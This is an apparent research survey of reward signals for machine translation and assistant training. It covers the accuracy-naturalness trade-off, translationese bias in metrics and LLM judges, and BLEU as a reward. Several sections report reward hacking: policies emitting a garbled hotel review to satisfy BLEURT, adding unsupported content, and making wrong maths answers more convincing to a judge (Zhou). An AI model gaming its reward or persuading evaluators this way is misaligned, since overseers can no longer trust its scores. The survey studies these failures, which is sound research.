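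| Translations that give the gender | Accuracy | Distance from original English |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.902 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.98 |

It is unnatural to write "my female teacher" every time, though no single sentence here is wrong and some English speaker has surely written the phrase. Flamich and colleagues therefore define naturalness for a whole system and have no measure of it for one sentence. They accept that many individual translations are both accurate and natural.

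The same difference between the languages also causes problems in the other direction. A German translation of "My teacher is nice" normally needs either *Lehrer* (male) or *Lehrerin* (female), and the neutral *Lehrkraft* sounds bureaucratic. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of case, where every natural translation may add information missing from the source and a neutral one may require heavy paraphrasing.

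The example illustrates a conflict with an ideal measure of accuracy better than a conflict with BLEU or COMET, because Flamich and colleagues know of no current metric that explicitly checks for such losses. If the reference reads "My teacher is nice", a reference-based reward gives the natural sentence full marks. In longer texts, a translator can often convey the teacher's gender with a later "she".

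A second theorem, which is closer to how rewards behave, uses human translations rather than original text as the standard of naturalness. If source texts have more than one possible translation, no metric can have a best system that matches the distribution of human translations and still matches it after small changes in the data. For example, if 60% of translators would write one version of a sentence and 40% another, the best system for a metric always writes whichever version has the higher expected score. A policy trained without a KL penalty moves towards the same behaviour.

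### Tests on the 2024 translation contest

Nobody can search through all possible systems, so Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve for English to German with the test set of WMT's 2024 contest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,024 candidate translations of each source text. The researchers measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness with the average log-probability per token under a small language model, Gemma 2. For each source, they chose the candidate with the highest value of

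accuracy + w × log-probability per token

and they repeated this for values of w from 0.0001 to 10,000. As w increased, the chosen translations became less accurate and more natural on average, along a concave curve.

The curve's shape is weak evidence for the theory, because choosing candidates by a weighted sum produces a falling, concave curve from any set of candidates. More important, the candidates spread out along the curve. If the most accurate candidate had usually been the most natural too, the curve would have shrunk almost to a point. Flamich and colleagues explain in an appendix that the curve also overstates what a real system could achieve, because they picked the best candidate for each text by comparing candidates with the reference, which a real system would not have.

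All the systems in the contest fell below the curve, and the ones human raters judged best were closest to it. Flamich and colleagues then looked at the errors professional annotators had marked in English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese translations. They counted problems such as omissions and mistranslations as accuracy errors, and problems such as bad grammar and awkward style as fluency errors. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the best systems, the more accurate ones were less fluent. This trade-off was clearest for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

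This would explain why tuning to BLEU improved fluency for years and later stopped helping, since a system far below the curve can improve in accuracy and naturalness at once. The two-way tuning experiment is also consistent with this. The system tuned to paraphrases beat the other in both quality and fluency, which is possible only if the other was below the curve.

But part of the pattern among the best systems follows from how they were chosen. Flamich and colleagues highlight the systems that no other system beats on both accuracy and fluency. If one of these is more accurate than another, it must be less fluent, or it would beat the other on both. The plots do show that no single system was best at both.

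In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by counting every pair of systems in five WMT evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Ranking by accuracy errors and ranking by fluency errors gave opposite orders for 133 of the 463 pairs, with the share ranging from 26% to 33% across the evaluations. Unrelated ratings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the more accurate system is still usually the more fluent one. Some of the disagreements must come from noise in the ratings, especially between systems of similar quality. Even so, for more than a quarter of the pairs, a single score could match only one of the two rankings.

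### Unbabel's system

One entry in the 2024 contest shows how such a choice can mislead. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) ranked the entries by automatic metrics before the human results were ready, and warned that the human ranking would replace theirs. A system from the translation company Unbabel came first, but human raters judged other systems better.

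*TOWER-V2* (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Unbabel built its translation system. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 100 candidate translations of each source text. One method chose the candidate with the highest expected COMET score, using the other candidates in place of reference translations. Another ranked the candidates by a weighted sum of the model's probabilities and several learned metrics. The final system combined the two methods.

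This selection lowered the predicted error score for English–German from 1.26 to 0.91. GPT-4o scored 1.41 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.33. The scores came from a reference-free version of MetricX that Rei and colleagues had not used for selection. The system had the best score in all 11 language pairs.

Flamich and colleagues point out that Unbabel's system scored well for accuracy but less well for fluency, based on the professional annotators' markings. They conclude that optimising for COMET had made the system less fluent. This is plausible, but they did not compare its fluency with and without the selection step.

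In a small test by Rei and colleagues, in-house linguists rated 100 samples for overall quality. For English–German, translations chosen with COMET averaged 88.50 and ordinary ones 85.43, a significant difference. The linguists did not rate fluency and accuracy separately, so fluency may have fallen while accuracy rose by more. Still, choosing by metric seems to have improved the translations, but it distorted the comparison with other companies' systems. Other faults of learned metrics could have contributed to that distortion.

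### What the result depends on

The developer chooses the standard R. Flamich and colleagues used 20,000 entries from German news published in 2024, but the contest's test set also contained social media posts, transcribed speech and literature. A good translation of a chat message should not read like a newspaper, so some of the measured distance comes from differences in genre.

Differences in topic are a deeper problem for the definition. German newspapers cover German politics far more than American ones do, so a critic can distinguish faithful translations of American news from original German news however well they read. By the formula, the translator is not perfectly natural, even though nothing is wrong with the style. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing original German text on the same subjects as the source texts.

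Measuring naturalness by perplexity adds a different difficulty. Flamich and colleagues show in an appendix what happens when a language model P scores the outputs of a system:

E[−log P(y)] = KL(Q_out, P) + H(Q_out)

The first term on the right is a proper distance between the system's output and P. The second is the entropy of the system's own output, which is low when the system always writes similar things. Such a system can therefore get a good score without being close to original text. Subtracting the entropy would correct this, but the contest data did not include the systems' own probabilities. Flamich and colleagues suggest estimating the entropy from the compressed size of the outputs. For the curve, they used the difference between the average log-perplexity of the outputs and that of German news, although two quite different kinds of text can have the same average.

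chrF measures accuracy by closeness to a reference, so part of the trade-off it shows may only reflect translationese in the references. In those cases, freer wording would lower the score without losing any meaning. Better references could remove that part of the trade-off, but not the conflict over *Lehrerin*.

The theorem does not give the size of the trade-off. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan and larger between German and Japanese, but their data included no closely related pair. They also found that learned metrics keep rising with fluency for longer than BLEU and chrF do, so a developer who uses a learned metric may have more room to improve before the conflict matters.

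### Reporting two scores

Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting systems by accuracy and naturalness instead of ranking them by one number. A developer can then choose a more accurate system for a contract and a more natural one for a novel.

The usual way of choosing a metric favours accuracy over fluency. WMT tests metrics by how well they agree with a total human score, which is roughly the accuracy penalty plus the fluency penalty. Whichever penalty varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. In the five evaluations that Shayegh and colleagues examined, accuracy contributed about 69% to 88% of the sum of the two variances. The total score put 96% of system pairs in the same order as accuracy, but only 76% in the same order as fluency. A metric can therefore do well in WMT's tests, and be chosen as a reward for that reason, even if it measures fluency poorly.

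Some of this imbalance is deliberate, because annotators may treat errors of meaning as more serious. The rest depends on which systems happened to take part. Shayegh and colleagues tried to remove that part by adding artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, drop this approach because nobody knows what a representative mix of systems would look like and the artificial ones distorted the results. They let the evaluator set the balance, then weight the real systems to achieve it, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. A developer of literary translation could raise the share of fluency and check whether the same metric still ranks first.

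### Rewarding naturalness directly

In reinforcement learning, each output eventually needs a single number, but a developer can calculate accuracy and naturalness separately and decide how to combine them. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, did this for English novels and other books translated into Dutch. Their content reward c was the COMET score, and their naturalness reward n was the probability that a classifier gave to the more natural of two kinds of text. The combined reward was the harmonic mean:

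reward = 2 / (1/c + 1/n)

The reward was zero if the translation quality score c was below 0.85 or the naturalness score n was below 0.5, so naturalness could not make up for a bad translation. Lai and colleagues also continued ordinary training on the human references, at half weight, to keep the policy near its starting point.

The researchers tried three classifiers. One preferred human to machine translation, one preferred original Dutch to human translation, and one preferred original Dutch to machine translation. The table compares the results with those of the starting model and of a model trained on tagged data, much like the English–French model with tags for original and translated text. "Human-like" is the share of outputs that a classifier labelled as human rather than machine translation, and "original-like" is the share labelled as original Dutch rather than human translation.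 MTLD measures lexical variety and is higher when a text goes on longer before its words start to repeat.

| | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | Human-like | Original-like | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 2.66 | 18.9% | 28.1% | 90.4 |
| Human over machine translation | 80.6 | 2.63 | 33.4% | 26.1% | 93.3 |
| Original over human translation | 79.9 | 2.83 | 24.0% | 34.0% | 91.0 |
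| Original over machine translation | 80.1 | 2.75 | 33.3% | 28.7% | 91.8 |
| Tagged data | 79.7 | 3.05 | 43.2% | 33.5% | 96.8 |
| Human translation | – | – | 69.3% | 32.9% | 96.0 |

Lai and colleagues consider the human-over-machine reward the best because it increased variety without reducing accuracy. It is less clear that it moved the policy closer to original Dutch, which is what naturalness means in the theorem. The classifier that separates original Dutch from machine translation labelled 26.6% of the policy's outputs as original, up from 17.6% for the starting model. The classifier that separates original Dutch from human translation labelled slightly fewer as original than it did for the starting model. The two rewards that favoured original Dutch both reduced accuracy somewhat. Lai and colleagues suspect this happened because the continued training pulled the policy towards translated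 references while the classifier pulled it away from them.

Removing that continued training made the loss of accuracy clearer. With the reward for original over human translation, it raised the original-like share from 34.0% to 43.5%, well above the figure for human translators, but lowered COMETKiwi from 79.9 to 77.5. Accuracy fell about three times as much for each of these further points as for each point gained with the continued training in place. A concave curve would produce that pattern, but these policies may not have been near the curve.

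A classifier that scores one sentence at a time also can't measure naturalness as the theorem defines it. The policy gets the highest reward by always writing whatever looks most original, even if its output is less varied than that of real authors. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only the preference for original over human translation, without COMET, the original-like share rose slightly, to 30.3%, while lexical diversity (MTLD) fell from 90.4 to 26.8. Adding COMET brought MTLD back to 91.0. The policies also learned to repeat punctuation marks, which the researchers had to delete afterwards. Anyone using such a reward should therefore measure variety over the whole output as well as the classifier's score.

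Lai and colleagues tested only one language pair with a small model, and ran no large human evaluation. One of their examples shows why such an evaluation matters. They praise the best policy for translating "community hikes" as *gemeenschapshikes*, where the model trained on tagged data wrote *gemeenschapsfietsen* ("community bicycles"). *Gemeenschapshikes* has the right meaning but is nearly a copy of the English, whereas the human translator wrote *groepsuitstapjes* ("group outings").

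Several translation projects from 2026 combine two scores in one reward, but in each case both scores measure accuracy as Flamich and colleagues define it. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on COMET or COMETKiwi alone made BLEU fall quickly, as the policy learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. The remedy was to add BLEU to the reward. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, gives equal weight to MetricX and a version of chrF. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) combines COMETKiwi with LaBSE, which compares the meanings of the source and the output. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.528, so each adds information, but both compare the output with the source.

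None of these three rewards has a separate term for resembling original text. Such a term can be computed without references, but it requires a good sample of original writing in each language, which many of the 1,600 languages may lack.

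## Whether learned metrics, model judges or reference-free scores remove the bias

BLEU favours literal translations because it counts words shared with the reference. A developer can instead use a metric that compares meaning, ask a language model to judge the output, or use a score that needs no reference. All of these reduce the reward for copying the reference's wording. But every score relies on some standard of a good translation, and the standards behind these scores have faults that a policy can learn to exploit.

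### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT takes the output and a reference as input. Like COMET, it starts from a pre-trained language model, so it can match words with the same meaning, such as *weil* and *da*, and should penalise a free translation less than BLEU does, though it can still penalise it somewhat. Paraphrased references had helped even YiSi-1, which also compares meaning, so the style of the reference must have affected its scores.

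The ratings used to train a metric can also bias it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) notes that COMET-22 was trained partly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. In the 2017 and 2018 contests, raters saw the reference but not the source, so the metric could have learned to prefer the reference's wording. The effect is probably modest, because ratings made from the reference mostly agree with those made from the source.

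A more serious problem is that training can find outputs that don't deserve their high scores. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained translation systems on references in the ordinary way. They then trained each system to raise a metric's expected score over 12 candidate translations of each sentence, much as Chen and Cherry had done with BLEU. They tried six metrics in six translation directions.

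Most of these runs were stable, but training an English–German system on BLEURT made it collapse. BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The system translated many unrelated sentences as a garbled hotel review that begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent"). It produced one version of the review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and another, differing by a single capital letter, for 386 more.

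BLEURT scores the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." A policy that learns to produce such text can score highly without matching the reference in style or meaning.

Yan and colleagues trace the subject of the review to the translation data, which contained many hotel reviews. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data, some of it artificial, had the same imbalance. Another metric, BARTScore, relies on the probability a language model assigns to a text, and it led a German–English system to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. The faults also varied with the language. BLEURT caused no such collapse in any of the three directions into English, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

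COMET and UniTE, a similar metric, were more robust. Training the English–German system on COMET raised its COMET score by 13% and its UniTE scores by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. BLEU may have fallen because the system chose different words with the same meaning as the reference. The rise in UniTE is weak evidence for this, though, because COMET and UniTE share a pre-trained model and may share its mistakes.

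Yan and colleagues got better results by combining several metrics, or by mixing in some ordinary training on the references. The added training protects against the policy producing hotel reviews, but again rewards the policy for matching the reference's exact wording.

### Checking one learned metric with another

A developer might train on one learned metric and check the result with a different one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each source text and used a metric to choose one. When the metric needed a reference, they used the other candidates as references, as in Unbabel's 2024 system. The table compares Gemini's ordinary output with the candidates that MetricX chose, averaged over 14 translation directions.

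| Score | Ordinary output | Chosen by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| COMETKiwi | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

Neither XCOMET nor COMETKiwi was used to make the choice, yet both scores rose. This would normally count as independent confirmation that the translations had improved.

Human raters disagreed with the metrics. They marked errors in translations of 400 source texts in each of six language directions, and generally found that candidates selected using a single metric were no better than the ordinary output. For Chinese to English, the candidates selected using MetricX were significantly worse. The learned metrics evidently shared some errors, which is unsurprising because they are trained on similar ratings.

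In one Chinese source text, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet", which is fluent but inaccurate. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX compared the candidates only with one another, not with the source, so a fluent mistake could be selected if enough candidates shared it.

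In languages with plenty of training data, selecting translations by a single metric generally made them more fluent but, in most translation directions, less accurate. Flamich and colleagues inferred the opposite pattern from Unbabel's system. The harm may depend on the metric and what the starting model already does well, so a developer should measure both fluency and accuracy.

The best method combined about ten metrics, from BLEU to MetricX. It ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and took the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found its choices significantly better than the ordinary output. The metrics probably have different faults, so a bad translation that one metric overrates is likely to rank lower on others.

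These results have limits. One person rated all the translations of a given source text, and several earlier studies had found that selection by a single metric did improve translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, which newer language models already have. The WMT organisers Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs.

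### What references still contribute

Learned metrics share many faults, which raises the question of whether scorers still need references. The 2025 WMT metrics task compared 48 scorers, some of which used references, on 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, professional translators wrote the references from scratch instead of correcting machine output.

Whether these scorers remove the bias depends on the task. Large language models were best at identifying the better of two translation systems. On single segments of text, the best scorers were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three older metrics that compare an output with its reference and were not trained on ratings. They beat both the language models and the learned metrics that had recently done well. Lavie and colleagues call this segment-level result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

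The choice of test data may have contributed. The organisers picked source texts that were hard to translate, and raters judged only the half of these texts where the systems' translations differed most. On a difficult passage, a reference shows how a professional understood the source, which a scorer might not infer from the source alone.

A reward has to score single outputs, so the segment-level result matters more here than the system-level one. It still doesn't justify training on chrF, because these outputs came from systems that mostly weren't optimised for it. A policy trained on chrF can learn to use the reference's wording without translating any better, as happened with BLEU.

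Errors in the references also affect the score. Kim and colleagues replaced names in human references with other names and found no metric that reliably detected the changes, which reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems.

### Translationese bias in model judges

A model judge can do without a reference more easily than most metrics can. *TASER* (2025) describes a judge based on OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. On data from the 2024 contest, its best version without references scored 0.872 for agreement with human raters about which systems were better, negligibly different from the 0.868 for its best version with references.

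Adding a reference can mislead a judge. In one test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked sentences for errors against a source article. Giving it a reference as well raised the share of errors it found from 84% to 93%, but also raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference and treated differences from it as mistakes.

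But a judge without a reference isn't neutral about style. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, report that judges tend to favour machine-translated text over human references, especially in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). They took human-written answers in 30 languages and ran each one through a machine translation round trip to get a second version of about the same length. The judge saw both versions twice, in opposite orders. The researchers discarded any pair on which its choice changed with the order, and defined the severity of the bias as

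severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

With GPT-4o as the judge, severity was lowest in languages with a lot of training data and rose as the amount of data fell.

Zhang and colleagues' detailed figures come from a harder version of the test, where the machine text contains an added mistake, such as a false claim in a summary. The human version then has better content, so an ideal judge would score zero. The table gives the severity of a judge's bias before and after their proposed remedy, on three kinds of task.

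| Task | High-resource languages | Medium | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 9.1% → 4.3% | 11.1% → 5.5% | 27.2% → 16.4% |
| Reading tests | 8.1% → 1.2% | 9.1% → 1.3% | 12.6% → 9.7% |
| Summaries | 7.1% → 2.2% | 9.5% → 1.2% | 17.2% → 6.9% |

For instructions in Yoruba, the untreated judge chose the machine version 47% of the time, compared with 5% in Japanese.

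Even in Yoruba, the judge chose the human version slightly more often, so these figures don't show that it usually prefers translationese. They also can't separate a preference for translationese from a failure to notice the added mistake, and a judge that reads Yoruba poorly would have trouble both recognising translationese and noticing the mistake. The test without added mistakes is better evidence of a preference about style, but some of its "human" references are themselves translations, so it partly measures a preference between two kinds of translated text.

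One of the two causes Zhang and colleagues propose is that models trained mostly on English represent other languages in a partly English way. For each text, they measured how close the judge's internal representation was to its average representation of English. The judge chose the machine version more often when its representation of that version was closer to English than its representation of the human one.

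The other proposed cause is predictability. For a text y of T tokens with the English translation e, they calculated

surprisal(y) = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | e, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is low when the model could easily have predicted the text from the English. When the judge chose the machine version, that version tended to have the lower surprisal. This fits the preference for literal Swedish that Kunz and colleagues found in smaller models. Both findings are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data.

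If predictability is part of the cause, removing the reference won't remove the bias towards literal text, because the judge would reward wording that follows English even when no reference contains it.

Their remedy, DIBJudge, splits the judge's representation of a text into two parts. One part learns to predict closeness to English and predictability, and the developer discards it after training. The judge makes its decision from the other part. The training loss is

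loss = judging error + β × compression + γ × bias capture + λ × overlap

The compression term limits how much information the judging part can carry. The bias capture term is the error in predicting the two suspected causes from the discarded part, and the overlap term penalises correlations between the two parts. Ordinary fine-tuning on judging examples hardly changed the severity on instructions in low-resource languages (26.6%, against 27.2% for the untreated judge), so these extra terms must account for the reduction in the table.

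The separation seems to work. A simple classifier could tell human from machine text with 82% accuracy using the representations of an ordinary fine-tuned judge, but did no better than chance (50%) using the part on which DIBJudge bases its decisions. DIBJudge also scored 91.4% on a general test of judging in 23 languages, compared with 88.6% for the best earlier judge trained on the same data.

However, a judge that can't tell human from machine text also can't reward a policy for writing like a person. The remedy reduces the push towards translationese, but a developer who wants natural output would still need a separate reward for it. Tests on fixed pairs of texts also don't show how a policy would behave after long training against the judge.

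The bias doesn't always reach the policy. The Norwegian policy that Samuel and colleagues trained with a model judge stayed fluent, perhaps because it already wrote well and produced few literal responses for the judge to reward.

### Rewards that use no human reference

Several recent projects in reinforcement learning for translation have removed human references from training. How their rewards are likely to go wrong depends on what they are based on instead.

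*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* fine-tunes NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, using the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE scores as the reward. The training data is about 1,000 English sentences per target language, with no translations. The reward therefore depends on the source text and on what the two scorers learned earlier, COMETKiwi from human ratings and LaBSE from pairs of translated sentences.

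Scores on chrF++, which counts shared runs of characters and words, rose in all 13 languages tested. The largest gain was 5 points, for Traditional Chinese. Ordinary fine-tuning on human translations of the same sentences did somewhat better on average after three passes through the data, but it needed a translation of every sentence.

For Japanese, fine-tuning on references gained 1.5 points of chrF++ and 0.006 of COMET-22, while training with a reference-free reward gained 0.9 and 0.018. The policy trained on that reward may have found good translations worded differently from the references. But all the main automatic measures compared outputs with human references, so they can't show whether the outputs became more natural.

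For Yoruba, the larger of two NLLB models gained only 0.12 chrF++ points, and its COMET-22 score fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. COMETKiwi also ranked Yoruba translations of known relative quality less reliably than LaBSE did. A scorer that depends on past human ratings is likely to be weakest in languages with few rated translations, which often lack references too.

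Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a reward model to improve translations of informal Chinese video subtitles. They had no human translations, so they treated GPT-4o's translations as the good examples and those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the bad ones. After training, the reward model scored GPT-4o's version higher in 99.5% of pairs.

They then kept this reward model fixed and trained the smaller model against it. The reward rose throughout, but the quality of the outputs, as judged by GPT-4o, first improved and then got worse. The smaller model had started to add content that wasn't in the source. It also did worse than a model that was only fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations.

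The researchers blame the change in the policy's outputs. The only policy outputs in the reward model's training data came from the starting model, so the data lacked the kinds of mistake the policy made later. The reward model's near-perfect accuracy may also have been misleading, because it could have learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's by their style without learning much about translation accuracy.

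Their solution was to update the two models in turn. After each round of training, the reward model learns from the policy's latest translations and some older ones. It also learns to predict BLEU scores against GPT-4o's translations, because training was unstable without this. At scoring time the reward model takes only the source and the output, but its standard comes from GPT-4o's wording, so machine-written references have in effect replaced human ones. Since GPT-4o also judged the final translations, some of the measured improvement could come from sounding like GPT-4o.

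In *Breaking Consensus Bias*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the standard for reward from the policy's own outputs. Earlier methods of this kind took a majority vote among those outputs, which tends to make them more and more alike. Jiang and colleagues instead weight candidates by the model's confidence, encourage more varied sampling, and concentrate training on the tokens the model is least certain about. They report an average gain of 2.52 points over other methods without references and 0.63 over methods that use them.

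The reward here depends on the model's existing predictions, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate a particular translator, and the varied sampling should help it find other wordings. But confident predictions can be wrong, and if the model starts out biased towards literal phrases, its own labels could reinforce that bias.

### The case for keeping references

The best argument for references is that they give the reward a check that persuasive wording can't defeat. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained, mainly on school mathematics problems, using the opinions of a judge that never saw the correct answers. During training, the models learned to make wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepted more and more of their answers even though the share that were correct hardly changed.

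Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers, and requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the known correct answer, the judge's approval did not inflate. The inflation was much smaller for models that already got most answers right, so a strong translation model may be at less risk than a weak one.

Having the judge work out its own answer before assessing the model's made a large difference. This is harder to apply to translation, where there are many correct outputs. A judge that translates the source first could use its translation to check names, numbers and meaning. But if it rewards closeness to that translation, the translation becomes a new reference in the judge's own style.

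A human reference can help a scorer catch a fluent mistranslation, but it can also pull the policy towards the translator's phrasing. Developers who keep references would do best to use them to check content and to score style separately. The table lists what each type of scorer depends on and how it can fail.

| Scorer | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and chrF | The reference's wording | Favours literal output and repeats errors in the reference |
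| Learned metric with a reference (BLEURT, COMET, MetricX) | The reference and past human ratings | Gives high scores to meaningless text or fluent mistakes, which similar metrics may also miss |
| Learned metric without a reference (COMETKiwi) | The source and past human ratings | Becomes unreliable in languages with few ratings |
| Model judge with a reference | The reference and the judge's training data | Treats correct wording as an error when it differs from the reference |
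| Model judge without a reference | The judge's training data | Favours text that is predictable from English, and accepts convincing errors |
| Reward model trained on a stronger model's translations | The stronger model's output | Rewards that model's style, and misses new kinds of error as the policy changes |
| Labels from the policy itself | The policy's own confidence | Reinforces mistakes and literal habits that the policy already has |

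## Rewarding general assistants for matching reference answers

The best evidence that rewarding a match with a single reference answer can work comes from general assistants, although such a reward might seem even less sensible there than in translation. A request to an assistant determines much less of what the response should say than a source sentence determines of its translation, since there are many good cover letters and travel plans.

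### Training on BLEU

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked whether BLEU picks the answers that people prefer. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with users 65.1% of the time.

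Two trained reward models did slightly better, at 76.7% for one with 8 billion parameters and 77.6% for one with 27 billion. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model, without explaining the difference. The 77.6% figure is safer to use because it comes from the results section, which reports both models together. With that figure, BLEU is 3.4 points behind the larger model instead of 1.4.

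Chang and colleagues started with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They drew 50,000 prompts with reference answers from Tulu 3, a public dataset. People had written 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the models with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt and using BLEU as the reward.

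Other runs used the smaller reward model or a random number as the reward, or used ordinary fine-tuning on the references. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of general requests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
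| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on references, same number of steps as BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward improved it nearly as much as training with the reward model, and a fast implementation of BLEU runs about 48 times as fast as the reward model. The random reward hardly helped, so the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning alone. BLEU also did not seem to hurt open-ended writing. On the creative tasks of one benchmark, the model trained with BLEU scored 66.7 and the model trained with the reward model scored 67.2.

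The BLEU-trained model also made fewer unsupported claims. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, which extracts the factual claims from an answer and searches the web for support. On three sets of questions, the share of supported claims was 3 to 8 points higher with BLEU than with the reward model, and it was also higher than after one pass of fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show how much BLEU training improved that model.

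VeriScore can also miss errors. It accepted one published answer's claim that Kane Tanaka was the oldest living person, although the answer describes itself as current to October 2023 and she had died in 2022.

### Why BLEU can help a weak model

A base model often fails so badly that almost any change bringing its answer closer to a decent reference would improve it. For example, when asked for newspaper headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit.

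A reference from a strong model also contains facts and formatting that a weaker policy lacks. In one Chatbot Arena prompt, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer had the same figure (6.1 billion) and the same two language labels as the reference, so it got a higher BLEU score (0.18 against 0.10). BLEU scores matched human judgments much less closely on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

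A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts, grouped by the starting model's BLEU scores. The benchmark average reached 45.3 with the lowest-scoring prompts, where the model's answers were furthest from the references, and 38.8 with the middle group. With the highest-scoring prompts it was 33.4, slightly below the starting model's 34.3. BLEU seems to help while the model still has a lot to learn from the references, much as it did for weak translation systems.

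The references probably matter more than the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references for the same number of steps scored higher than training with BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models, and about the same on Llama. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, which used each reference about nine times, while BLEU training used each prompt once. Even so, a developer who already has good references can get similar results by fine-tuning on them, without reinforcement learning.

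### The effect of the reference's author

Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on references by different authors, using 1,000 difficult prompts.

| Author of the references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 dataset (people and models) | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training on Gemini's references brought almost no improvement, although Gemini was then first in the Chatbot Arena rankings, probably because the references were too long. They averaged 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, and the policy could write at most 512 tokens during training. It often could not avoid BLEU's brevity penalty, however good its answer was. In the earlier test of agreement with users, references much longer or shorter than the answers also worked worse. A developer should therefore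 check the length of the references before paying a top model to write them.

Some habits that became more common during training did not come from the references. After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6%. The starting models almost never opened with the word, and it appears in fewer than 1% of the Tulu 3 references. After training with the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!", at 35.2% for the larger model and 70.6% for the smaller one.

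Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from Qwen's original training. This is plausible, because the Llama models did not develop the habit. It also fits Choshen and colleagues' simulations, where even a constant reward made likely words more likely. Comparing the trained model's outputs with the references would not show where such a habit came from, so a developer also needs to compare those outputs with the starting model's.

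The human evaluation is weaker than the benchmark results. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One rated the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of the pairs, and if more than 5% were ties, preferred it more often than the BLEU version. Both annotators co-authored the paper, although they did not know which model had written which answer.

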